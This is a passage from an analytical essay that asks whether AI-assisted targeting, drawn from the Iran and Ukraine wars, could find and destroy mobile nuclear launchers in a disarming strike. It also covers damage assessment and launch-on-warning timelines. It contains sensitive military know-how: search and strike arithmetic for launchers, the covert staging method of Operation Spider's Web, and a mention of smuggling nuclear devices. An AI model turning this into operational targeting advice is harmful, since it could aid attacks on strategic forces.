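Drones could do this only because Iran could not keep them out. Reapers and Hermes drones are slow, and even Iran's weakened defences shot some of them down. The United States lost up to 11 of them in the 2026 campaign from all causes. Russia and China have much stronger air defences.

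The attackers also knew where to wait. If a launcher needs ten minutes from leaving its tunnel to firing, a drone flying at 200 km/h can reach it in time from up to 33 km away, provided somebody notices the launcher immediately. Covering all of Iran's 1.65 million square kilometres this way would take about 570 drones in the air at once, allowing for overlap. If the launchers all had to come out of 30 known bases (an invented number), at most 30 drones would be needed.

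Iran's choices made this easier. Lair noted that Iran had failed to disperse its launchers before the 2026 war. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the CNA Corporation, added that Iran had not invested in reloading launchers quickly in the field or recovering broken ones, so launchers had to return to places that drones were watching. Iraq's crews in 1991 had not depended on a few known tunnel entrances, as Iran's did.

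Finally, the attackers had weeks, so they could miss a launcher in the morning and hit it in the afternoon, or bomb the same tunnel every 12 hours. Their missile defences also stopped many of the missiles that were still launched. A. said it was impossible to reduce the launches to zero, and the air force had never expected to.

Iran can change some of these conditions without new technology. If crews cut their time in the open from ten minutes to five, a drone would have to start within 17 km of the launcher, and each drone could cover only a quarter as much area. If launchers left for the countryside before a war, the attacker would have to find them among ordinary trucks, which would require much better recognition software than it needed at the tunnels.

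## Whether battlefield speed carries over to nuclear forces

Drones over Iran hit some launchers within minutes of their leaving a tunnel, and Ukraine's forces now hit thousands of targets a day about as quickly. The argument from the battlefield to nuclear forces goes like this:

1. AI-assisted kill chains now strike battlefield targets within minutes.
2. Nuclear launchers are targets of the same kind.
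3. So the same kill chains would work against nuclear launchers.

There is good evidence for the first premise. The second is weak because, although a nuclear launcher is a truck like many others, an attacker would have to hunt it under very different conditions.

### Ukraine's kill chain

Ukraine's forces share a digital map called Delta, which combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. Volunteers began building it in 2014. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how Delta works in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*.

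An operator watches about 30 live video feeds chosen from a much larger pool. A program called Avengers scans the video and flags probable vehicles. The operator checks the picture, labels the object as far as the evidence allows, and publishes it to the map with its coordinates, time and source. A drone crew can then check whether the target is in range while an analyst refines the identification. The local commander can usually approve the strike without asking a higher headquarters. Artillery crews receive targets in a similar way through another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, which matches each target with guns in range.

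Ukraine's defence ministry reports that Avengers detects 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds per item. These figures do not include the rate of false alarms.

Ukrainian drone strikes now take three to five minutes from detection to strike, down from about 20, according to a New York Times report relayed in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*. A Business Insider article reposted by JL (2025) describes a far larger drop, from as much as 72 hours to two minutes. But the 72 hours was the time taken to pass on a target's details, while the two minutes includes the strike.

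*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports 200,218 drone strikes in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January. Delta also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. The count includes strikes on individual soldiers and enemy drones, so many of the targets had little in common with a missile launcher.

### Following one car

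American counterterrorism forces developed a slower method in Iraq and Afghanistan. A drone keeps one person or vehicle in view for days or weeks, so track custody has almost no gaps. Analysts record every stop and visitor, and commanders wait for a good moment to strike.

Keeping a drone over every mobile launcher would take many aircraft and people. The US Air Force has usually assigned about four Predator or Reaper drones to keep one overhead around the clock, because the others are flying out, coming back or under repair. In 2011 it estimated that one Predator patrol needed about 168 people, including dozens who processed and analysed the video. At that rate, following all of Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental missile launchers would take about 790 aircraft and 33,000 people. Software like Avengers could replace many of the analysts, but it wouldn't much reduce the number of aircraft.

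Long surveillance alone also can't correct a wrong identification. In August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, and the military decided that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians.

### The same army against launchers inside Russia

The Ukrainian forces that use Delta also hunt the launchers of Russia's Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. That hunt is an unusually direct test of the second premise.

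Ukraine had struck 12 ballistic missile launchers inside Russia by 13 November 2026, according to its defence minister in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Has Already Struck 12 Russian Ballistic Missile Launchers, Defense Minister Reveals*. It hit eight between the start of September and mid-October, destroying three and damaging five. At the end of November, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* that the pace had increased.

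Viktor Kevlyuk, a Ukrainian defence analyst, writes in LB.ua's *How to hunt missiles and the crews who launch them* (2026) that 14 Russian armies each have a missile brigade with 12 Iskander launchers, for a total of 168. On that count, Ukraine had hit at most about 7% of the launchers in a campaign of several months, while its drones hit some 6,600 other targets on an average day.

Even these small numbers are uncertain. President Zelensky announced Ukraine's first hit on an Iskander launcher in August 2026, but Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine Delivers First Ever Obliterating Strike on Russian Iskander Launcher* had reported such a hit more than a year earlier.

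Distance explains much of the difference. Iskander crews drive three to five hours along forest roads to a firing position to hide from satellites, a presidential adviser said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Destroying Russian missile launchers extremely difficult, expert warns*. Ukraine depends on other countries for satellite pictures, which can reveal loading hubs and vehicle tracks, and for early-warning radar data, which can locate a launcher after it fires. Kevlyuk notes that Ukraine can't keep aircraft watching the launch areas around the clock.

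Attacking mobile launchers also depends on communications. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's hunt for Russia's ballistic missile launchers* (2026), drone pilots need live video to hit a launcher, and they usually get it through Starlink satellite terminals. In occupied Ukraine, drones with these terminals often spot a launch and attack the launcher immediately. Ukraine normally can't use Starlink over Russia. Its software is the same on both sides of the border, so better target recognition would not make up for the missing video link.

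A drone's flight time also grows with distance. A drone flying from the border at an assumed 150 km/h needs 40 minutes to reach a launcher 100 km away and 80 minutes to reach one 200 km away. Launchers for intercontinental missiles can be much farther inland, and Russia bases some in Siberia.

Fast strikes near the front don't require air superiority. Neither side has it over Ukraine, so both use drones cheap enough to lose in large numbers. This works less well deeper inside Russia, because drones with the necessary range cost more and spend longer within reach of air defences. Ukrainian jets could carry faster missiles, but would have to fly within range of Russian missiles and fighters. Similarly, CSIS argues that aircraft can wait over a target area for a launcher to appear only if the attacker has air superiority, which the United States could not count on over China.

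### Attrition and disarming

Attrition means wearing down an enemy's forces over time. A campaign that destroys 70% of an enemy's launchers in a few weeks succeeds as attrition but fails as a disarming strike.

An enemy with 100 launchers, each firing one conventional missile a day, would fire 2,800 missiles in four weeks. If an attacker destroys 70 of the launchers over that period at a steady percentage rate, the enemy fires about 1,630. That reduction saves many lives and may decide the war. If the missiles are nuclear, the 30 launchers left at the end could still destroy 30 cities. The enemy also has no reason to wait four weeks, since it can order every crew to fire after the first few losses.

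*Iskander*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, draws a similar distinction for Russian missile strikes. Ukrainian interceptions matter less to Russia because it has time to attack a target repeatedly. In a war with NATO, Russia would need to be certain of destroying key targets, and even limited air defences could take away that certainty.

Misses are routine on the battlefield. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times article, describes three drones closing in on a Russian soldier. The first missed, so the duty officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. For a 90% chance of a hit, a commander needs 15 drones at a 15% success rate but only two at 75%.

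An attacker could apply the same arithmetic to nuclear launchers by aiming several weapons at each one from the start. If each weapon had a 75% chance of destroying its target and misses were independent, two weapons per launcher would leave about 12 of Russia's 198 launchers, and three would leave about three. A large arsenal can therefore make up for inaccurate weapons, but not for failing to find a launcher, unless the attacker is willing to bombard whole regions.

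In a disarming strike, the attacker needs a current location for every launcher at the same time. Ukrainian crews don't need this, because they strike targets as they find them and may get another chance at one they miss. The number of targets is less of an obstacle. Ukraine's 6,600 strikes a day come to between four and five a minute, and at that pace 198 launchers would take about 43 minutes.

### Practice, and the enemy's reply

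Ukraine's crews and software improve because they can try again. Over the past year Delta has collected 820,000 reports on the results of attacks, and Andreasen wants American forces to use such records to improve later models and missions. Russia has learned too, and RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* finds that it now has many reconnaissance staff with long experience of locating small, mobile targets.

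Russia's hunt for HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, shows how long it can take to learn to destroy mobile launchers. Ukraine had received 43 HIMARS, and Trench Art's *A Russian Missile Blew Up Another Ukrainian HIMARS* reports only three destroyed in the first 38 months of the full-scale war, with several others damaged. Then an elite Russian drone unit began using drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and destroyed a HIMARS on a dirt road 10 km from the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fiber-optic drones took out four HIMARS* (2025) gives a higher total, but even four would be fewer than one in ten of those Ukraine received.

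An attacker might practise parts of a disarming strike in a conventional war against another country, but not on the force it means to destroy. The war in Ukraine hasn't made Russia look more capable of a conventional attack on NATO's forces. A paper on Russian nuclear strategy posted by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the strain on Russian planning and surveillance casts doubt on whether Russia could carry out conventional counterforce strikes in a regional war.

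Russia responded to the launcher hunt within weeks. It moved some launchers back from about 100 km to about 200 km from the border, according to sources cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Hunts Russian Missile Launchers So Hard Moscow Pulls Them 100 Km*. It has also begun using a longer-range Iskander, which Ukrainian intelligence says can reach 550 km.

Forcing Russian launchers back from the border is a partial success for Ukraine. One of the Russian missiles has a range of about 250 km, so from 200 km behind the border it can reach only 50 km into Ukraine. Crews have also cancelled launches to avoid being hit. But an intercontinental missile loses nothing important by moving 100 km inland, and its new position may be harder to watch. A failed attack on nuclear launchers could also lead to something much worse than relocation, because the surviving crews might fire.

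### Operation Spider's Web

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. It struck the heavy bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and many of those bombers can also carry nuclear weapons.

Preparations took more than 18 months, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Operatives smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia and hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly didn't know what they were carrying, parked at fuel stations and lay-bys near air bases at agreed times. The SBU had already moved its people out of Russia. On 1 June, the SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, and the trucks then blew up.

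Pilots outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and autopilot software kept the aircraft stable when the signal lagged. The SBU had studied Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to find weak points such as fuel tanks, and it may have used material from that study to train image-recognition software for the final dive. CSIS thinks AI probably helped with aiming, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

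The drones attacked four bases, the nearest about 470 km from the Ukrainian border and the farthest, in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Independent counts are lower. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images confirmed 15 aircraft destroyed and that drone footage showed up to 23 hit. American officials told Reuters the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* put the number destroyed at about a dozen, including an estimated 11 strategic bombers.

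CSIS cites expert estimates that Ukraine may have put up to 70% of Russia's working strategic bombers out of action, but it also uses a count of 40 aircraft hit. If the drones hit only 20, the upper estimate falls to about 35%.

The operation shows that covert access can overcome distance. The drones, which cost $600–1,000 each, took off so close to the bases that air defences had almost no time to react. Russia's security services failed to detect the operation in time.

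The SBU's drone attack on the bombers proves much less about finding mobile launchers. The bombers stood in the open at known airfields, so the SBU could skip most of the search and park its trucks nearby. To attack a launcher hidden in a forest the same way, it would first have had to find the launcher. Mobile launchers in their garrisons are more like the bombers. Smuggled drones could wait near the gates and attack launchers as they drove out, which adds to the danger of keeping the whole force in garrison in peacetime.

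The operation was a great success as attrition, even by the lowest count, but it left Russia's submarines, silos and mobile missiles untouched. Sam Winter-Levy also pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a country worried about its deterrent could copy the method and smuggle small nuclear devices into an adversary's territory, where missile defences could not stop them.

### The case for transfer

Ukraine's poor results inside Russia may partly reflect its lack of things the United States has: its own satellites, fast long-range missiles and the freedom to use them without asking permission. The United States would also try much harder to find nuclear missiles because the stakes would be far higher, as Long and Green argued in their comparison with the 1991 Scud hunt. A $50 billion satellite programme would cost about $250 million for each of Russia's 198 launchers. An army wouldn't spend that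 much to find one howitzer, but a government might if it believed it could escape nuclear retaliation. If AI makes military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the same money would buy far more coverage.

Strategic launchers are also fewer and larger than artillery pieces, and they travel with escorts. Ukrainian troops add more than eight million objects to Delta every month, so following a few hundred launchers would be a small job for the software. Sensors can also sometimes detect vehicles through partial cover. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images* describes soldiers who spotted armoured vehicles under thick trees in commercial satellite pictures sent to their phones.

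But mobile launchers are harder to pick out because they are so rare among other vehicles. Few civilians drive near the front, so most vehicles there are worth attacking. If half the vehicles in view are military, a detector that catches 95% of them and has a 1% false-positive rate produces alarms that are correct 99% of the time. In the search for 100 launchers among a million trucks, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms were correct.

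Nuclear weapons also need much less precise target locations. A small drone has to hit the vehicle, but one nuclear warhead can disable any launcher within about 3 km, under the assumption used in the barrage calculations. In the three to five minutes Ukraine takes to strike a target after detecting it, a truck going 40 km/h travels 2 to 3.3 km. An attacker that matched those times with nuclear weapons would need only one or two warheads for each launcher it found.

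Ukraine achieves those times with drones that are already nearby, but a ballistic missile takes about 25 minutes to arrive. To get the full benefit of battlefield software, the attacker would have to put weapons almost as close to the launchers as Ukraine's drones are to the front, or keep updating missiles in flight with the launchers' positions.

Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence, accepts that it could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude. He and Lalwani put more weight on the defender's response. The defender could hang netting over roads, build more decoys or drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced technology. The higher stakes would also push it to spend more. Russia moved its Iskanders after losing a few launchers out of more than a hundred, and it has far more reason to protect the missiles that deter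 a nuclear attack.

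## Knowing what was destroyed and striking again

An attacker that misses a launcher can strike it again only if it knows the launcher survived. Battle damage assessment means judging what a strike destroyed, and American planners do it at three levels. The first is physical damage, which is what a sensor can see, such as a crater or a burnt chassis. The second is functional damage, which is whether the target can still do its job. Appearance is an unreliable guide to this, because a launcher with a scorched cab may still fire and one that looks untouched may have a broken hydraulic system. The highest level is the effect on the whole force, which in a disarming strike means the number of nuclear missiles the defender can still launch.

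### Shooting, looking and shooting again

An attacker can raise its chance of destroying a launcher by firing several weapons at once. It can also fire one, look at the result and fire again only if the launcher survived, a method known as shoot-look-shoot. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, compare the two methods for a weapon that kills its target 90% of the time. With up to two shots, either method gives a 99% chance of a kill, but shoot-look-shoot uses 1.1 weapons on average instead of two, because the attacker needs the second only one time in ten.

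If an attacker fires one weapon at each of 100 launchers, with an 80% chance of destroying each, 20 survive. With perfect damage assessment, the attacker fires 20 more weapons, one at each surviving launcher, and leaves four.

If it wrongly counts a fifth of the 20 survivors as dead, it ignores four of them and strikes the other 16. About three of those survive, so about seven launchers remain, even if none has moved or fired. For N launchers, a kill chance p and a share m of survivors wrongly counted as dead,

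survivors after two strikes = N × (1 − p) × [m + (1 − m) × (1 − p)]

= 100 × 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 7.2.

More strikes don't solve the problem if the attacker never looks again at the launchers it has crossed off.

| Strikes | Survivors with perfect assessment | Survivors if a fifth are counted as dead each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

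Donald Gaver and Patricia Jacobs of the US Naval Postgraduate School modelled this problem in the 1990s. They found in *Analytical Models for Battlespace Information Operations (BAT-IO)* that the effectiveness of a strike was very sensitive to errors in damage assessment.

Mistaking a dead launcher for a live one is a much less serious error, because it only wastes a weapon. An attacker can therefore treat every launcher as alive until it has proof of a kill. Glazebrook and Washburn describe a model by Manor and Kress in which a sensor confirms some kills and otherwise reports nothing. Suppose the sensor confirms 60% of kills and never confirms a false one. After the first strike, the attacker has confirmed 48 kills and fires at the other 52 launchers, 32 of which are already destroyed. Four launchers survive, as with perfect assessment, but the attacker has used 152 weapons instead of 120.

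The attacker could also fire two weapons at every launcher from the start, without checking the results in between. That takes 200 weapons and again leaves four surviving launchers if the two weapons fail independently, which they may not. Suppose that half of the 20% failure rate comes from aiming at the wrong place. Ten launchers then survive however many weapons the attacker fires at those places, and about 11 survive in total. Checking after the first weapon might reveal that the launcher was never at the target location.

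### Survivors that move

An attacker can take its time assessing a strike on silos because a surviving silo stays where it is, but a surviving truck can drive away. If the attacker needs ten minutes to get and analyse an image, and its second missile flies for 25 minutes, a truck moving at 40 km/h can be up to 23 km away when the missile arrives, anywhere in an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. Cutting the ten minutes to one would reduce the area to about 940 square kilometres.

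The crew also knows by then that it is under attack. In the example with 100 launchers, if half of the 16 that the attacker correctly identifies as surviving get out of reach or fire before the second weapons arrive, the number that escape destruction rises from about seven to about 14.

Israeli crews flying drones over Iran largely avoided this delay because they could see a miss immediately and shoot again. An attacker without drones overhead has to wait for a satellite to pass, and the first picture may be unclear.

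### Looking through the effects of a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion near the ground throws up dust and starts fires. The dust and smoke hide the area from cameras, and the heat can hide a warm engine from thermal sensors. Radar can see through smoke, but nuclear explosions also ionise the air, which can disrupt radar and radio links. An attacker that has fired hundreds of warheads may have trouble getting pictures of the damage, sending them home or passing new orders to its forces. Its analysts would have only minutes to assess a site, whereas in a conventional air campaign they can come back to it for days.

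The wreckage may not help much either. Close to the explosion, there may be too little of a vehicle left to identify. Farther out, the attacker would see many burnt or overturned trucks and have to work out whether one had been the launcher. A barrage would leave more wrecks to check. In the earlier example, a launcher that had driven for 30 minutes could be anywhere in 1,260 square kilometres. With one similar truck for every ten square kilometres, that area would contain about 126 other wrecks.

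Nuclear weapons give the attacker one advantage, because American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect and locate nuclear explosions. Commanders could learn quickly whether a warhead had exploded in the right place. If another sensor had kept the launcher in view until that moment, they could infer that it was destroyed without finding the wreck. After a barrage, this inference is only as reliable as their estimate of how far the launcher could have moved.

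### Claimed and verified kills, 1991 and 1999

During the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders announced that aircraft had destroyed 30 fixed and 16 mobile Scud launchers, Time magazine later reported. Iraq maintained that it had lost no launchers to air attack. After the war, it destroyed some launchers under United Nations supervision and claimed to have scrapped the rest itself, and the UN had no evidence to the contrary. A Pentagon spokesman conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought".

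Aircrews had reported many more hits than commanders announced. According to a later US Department of Defense account, they reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. Most, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds in sensor data. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

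The pilots' reports were plausible at the time. An aircrew that bombs a long vehicle at night and sees it burn has good evidence of physical damage. But the pilots had misidentified their targets, and a clearer picture of the fire would not have corrected that mistake.

The gap was also large in Kosovo, where NATO aircraft attacked Serbian armour for weeks. Investigators later searched the ground on foot and by helicopter. Newsweek reported in 2000 that an unpublished US Air Force study had found far fewer wrecks than commanders had claimed. The official review, published in September 1999, gave much higher totals than that study.

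| | Claimed as the war ended | Official review | Ground search, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Guns and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The official reviewers also accepted cockpit video, satellite pictures and witness accounts as evidence when there was no wreck. Serbian troops had time to tow vehicles away, so the reviewers had some reason to do this, and the ground search probably gives too low a figure. But Serbian troops had also built dummy tanks and guns, and a burning dummy can look real on cockpit video.

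### How many launchers Iran lost

Many of the kills in the two campaigns against Iran are on video, but the totals are still disputed. During the 2025 war, some senior Israeli military sources put Iran's launcher losses at two-thirds and others at about half, according to The Jerusalem Post. The detailed Israeli count was 293 launchers out of 480, or 61% of the force, but this included 95 launchers that Israel had shut inside tunnels. Without them, the share falls to 41%.

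The same ambiguity returned in 2026. Israel said it had "neutralized" 60% of Iran's launchers in the first week. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out*, that figure included both destroyed launchers and ones that were merely unusable, and 100 to 200 launchers were still active. Nearly three weeks into the war, The Jerusalem Post reported that one senior Israeli source put the share destroyed or neutralized at 75% of about 470 launchers, and that another, four days later, put it at only around 60%, a difference of about 70 launchers.

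By early April, the American and Israeli figures were even further apart. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence judged roughly half of the launchers to be intact. Israeli military officials said only 20–25% were operational. Israel left out launchers that were buried or trapped in tunnels, while the American total may have included them. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, called CNN's report "completely wrong" and said American forces were far ahead of schedule, but he did not give a different number of launchers.

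If the American figure included buried launchers, the two estimates are compatible. Out of 470 launchers, about 235 would have been destroyed, about 95 to 120 would still be working, and the other 115 to 140 would be buried but intact. Decoys may also account for some of the difference, because destroying a decoy adds a kill to the count without removing a launcher.

American assessments from early May were more favourable to Iran. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report, says Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Across the country, about 90% of its underground missile facilities were partly or fully operational, and it still had about 70% of its mobile launchers. At some sites Iran could launch missiles from pads, but at others it could only use the launchers inside to move missiles elsewhere.

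American commanders had contributed to this recovery by sealing many tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites, because they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Satellite pictures of a reported missile base near Kangavar in western Iran showed that strikes had damaged two tunnel entrances and the road to them by March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*. Weeks later, the entrances were open and the road was paved.

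Reopened tunnels can't fully explain the rise from half to 70%. If the April estimate already included buried launchers, digging them out would not have raised it, and the additional 20% of the force, some 94 launchers, must have another explanation. The public reports don't show whether Iran repaired or built some launchers, American analysts decided that some earlier kills were false, or the two estimates used different starting totals.

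The White House responded to the May report by repeating that Iran's military had been "crushed". Two days after the report, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, told senators that the leaked figures were "not accurate", but he gave no number of his own, according to *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026). The paper is from FDD, a Washington research institute that sees a strong case for further strikes. FDD estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers, but can't say how many of those were destroyed and how many were only damaged or inaccessible.

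Missile counts varied just as much. Around the start of April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. FDD cites an Israeli air force official who estimated on 5 April that Iran still had just over 1,000 that could reach Israel. Donald Trump said in May that Iran had 18% of its missiles left, and in June he said 22%, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. By November, American intelligence put the number at 1,500 to 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Even the lower figure is more than half the estimated pre-war stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

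### What AI can add to the assessment

Change detection software aligns two images of the same place from different times and marks the differences. It could check every strike site as soon as new pictures arrive and pass unclear cases to analysts. It could also monitor places that a tired staff might neglect, such as a tunnel closed for a month. Satellite images from November 2026 showed digging and new buildings at two Iranian missile bases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026). Software could flag changes like these soon after they appear.

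Radar can reveal disturbances too small to see in an ordinary picture. If a satellite records the same ground twice from almost the same position, software can compare the phase of the echoes (where each returning wave is in its cycle). The pattern stays much the same over undisturbed ground and breaks up where a truck or bulldozer has shifted the soil. The comparison could expose fresh digging at a tunnel entrance, but it would be less useful around a nuclear explosion, where the blast has disturbed the ground for kilometres.

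In the example of 100 launchers, if software cut the share of survivors wrongly counted as destroyed from a fifth to a twentieth, a second strike would leave about five launchers instead of seven. Perfect assessment would leave four. This assumes that the images contain the evidence and analysts were missing it.

An attacker usually lacks evidence that a launcher in a sealed tunnel has been destroyed. A picture of a collapsed entrance doesn't show whether a launcher is behind it, whether the tunnel has another exit, or how soon the crew could dig its way out. A site's inactivity doesn't prove that its launchers were destroyed, either. The Jerusalem Post describes an Iranian site, in an area of water infrastructure, that was quiet for most of the first three weeks of the war before a missile team emerged and fired at Israel.

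Whether to count a launcher trapped in a tunnel as lost depends on the purpose of the strike. Israel wanted fewer missiles to land on its cities that week, so it made sense to count trapped launchers as lost. But a nuclear-armed government could retaliate a month later, so a trapped launcher counts as a survivor of a disarming strike unless the attacker can keep the tunnel closed indefinitely.

### An unknown number at the start

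Images of destroyed launchers don't show how many the defender had before the attack. An attacker that knows of 100 launchers could destroy every one and verify each kill correctly. If the defender had 105, the attacker's assessment would show complete success while five launchers remained.

The United States made this kind of mistake in 1991. According to wartime assessments, aircraft had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites that planners had linked to Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that UN inspectors later found other possible sites that were not on the list. The 16 were therefore a smaller share of the real total than planners had thought. The size of Iraq's missile force was also uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives pre-war estimates of between 400 and 1,000 missiles, and only rough figures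 for the launchers.

An attacker can estimate how many launchers it has missed by comparing independent lists of those it has found, as biologists do when they count wild animals. Suppose it finds 90 launchers in satellite images and 60 through radio intercepts, with 54 on both lists. The images then show 54 of the 60 launchers known from radio, or 90%. If they show the same share of all launchers, the total is 90 divided by 0.9, or 100. The two lists together contain 96 different launchers, so about four are missing from both.

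The method works only if a launcher that avoids one kind of sensor is no more likely to avoid the other. A defender could break that assumption by keeping ten extra launchers in tunnels, with no radio traffic, from the day they leave the factory. Both lists would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 100.

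## Striking before the other side launches on warning

An attacker that strikes, checks the damage and strikes again is counting on the defender not to fire in the meantime. But a defender with early-warning satellites can learn of an attack within minutes of the first launch and fire its own missiles before anything lands. Knowing every launcher's position would not help the attacker in that case, because its weapons would hit empty launchers. If there is a 50% chance that the defender fires in time, better sensors cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above 50%.

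### When to reply

A government that launches on warning fires after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead arrives. A government that launches under attack waits for the first nuclear explosions and fires while other warheads are still on their way. A government that rides out the attack waits until it is over and retaliates with whatever is left. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, uses these definitions. Some analysts also use "launch under attack" for firing before any warhead has landed.

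Only a defender that rides out the attack gives the attacker time for a second strike. If the defender launches under attack, the attacker has only the minutes between its first explosion and its last. The United States does not say which it would do. According to Hays, U.S. plans contain elements of launch on warning, launch under attack and riding out the attack, so that no adversary can count on a delay.

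### The defender's clock

*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives the American timetable for responding to a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. The timetable comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of fast launch procedures.

| Minutes after launch | What happens in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
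| 1–4 | Analysts work out the launch point, the type of missile and its path |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10 | Ground radars detect the warheads, and the teams confirm the attack |
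| 10–17 | The president and advisers decide |
| 30 | The warheads explode |

The last 13 minutes are for sending the order and launching. The Pentagon's command centre sends a short coded message over several radio and satellite links at once, and two people at each launch site must check it. Blair wrote in 2016 that missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after a president's order, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. If the president gave the order at minute 17, the silo missiles would therefore launch at about minute 22.

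American doctrine allows silo-based missiles to launch on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. This rule is called dual phenomenology because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles. Something that causes a false reading in an infrared camera is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

Less is public about Russia's timetable. The best-known account, a 1997 Scientific American article by Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, said that an American submarine off Norway could hit Moscow within 15 minutes. In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket carrying Norwegian scientific instruments rise from that direction and could not identify it. President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers over an activated nuclear briefcase. Officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which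 according to the article was only a few minutes before the procedural deadline for a response.

Russia's mobile missiles could take part in a launch on warning without leaving their garages, because many of the garages have roofs that slide open for firing.

### China's warning satellites

China used to plan for a much slower response. It stored its warheads away from its missiles, so retaliation would have taken hours or possibly days, according to the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security. It now appears to be developing the option to retaliate quickly, in what the Pentagon calls an early-warning counterstrike.

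The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military contains most of the public detail. According to Erickson's (2025) summary, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile about 90 seconds after launch, and a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes. (These 90 seconds are unrelated to the 90-second American decision time in the studies that Stanciuc described.) Large ground radars can then probably detect the missiles from thousands of kilometres away. The report also found, according to the Heritage Foundation, that China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025 and has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. In December 2024, Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon considered consistent with rehearsing a launch from silos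 under time pressure, according to Asia Times.

These publications all repeat one Pentagon report, so their agreement adds no evidence, but Chinese sources do add some. In a white paper of November 2025, the Chinese government says it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The Washington Post reported, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that Chinese military textbooks and internal publications suggest that nuclear brigades are on higher alert and may be moving towards launch on warning.

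Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, including nuclear forces on alert and sensors that can track an attack. The Center for Global Security Research warns that American officials have tended to assume the worst about Chinese nuclear policy, and that the worst case is not necessarily the most likely.

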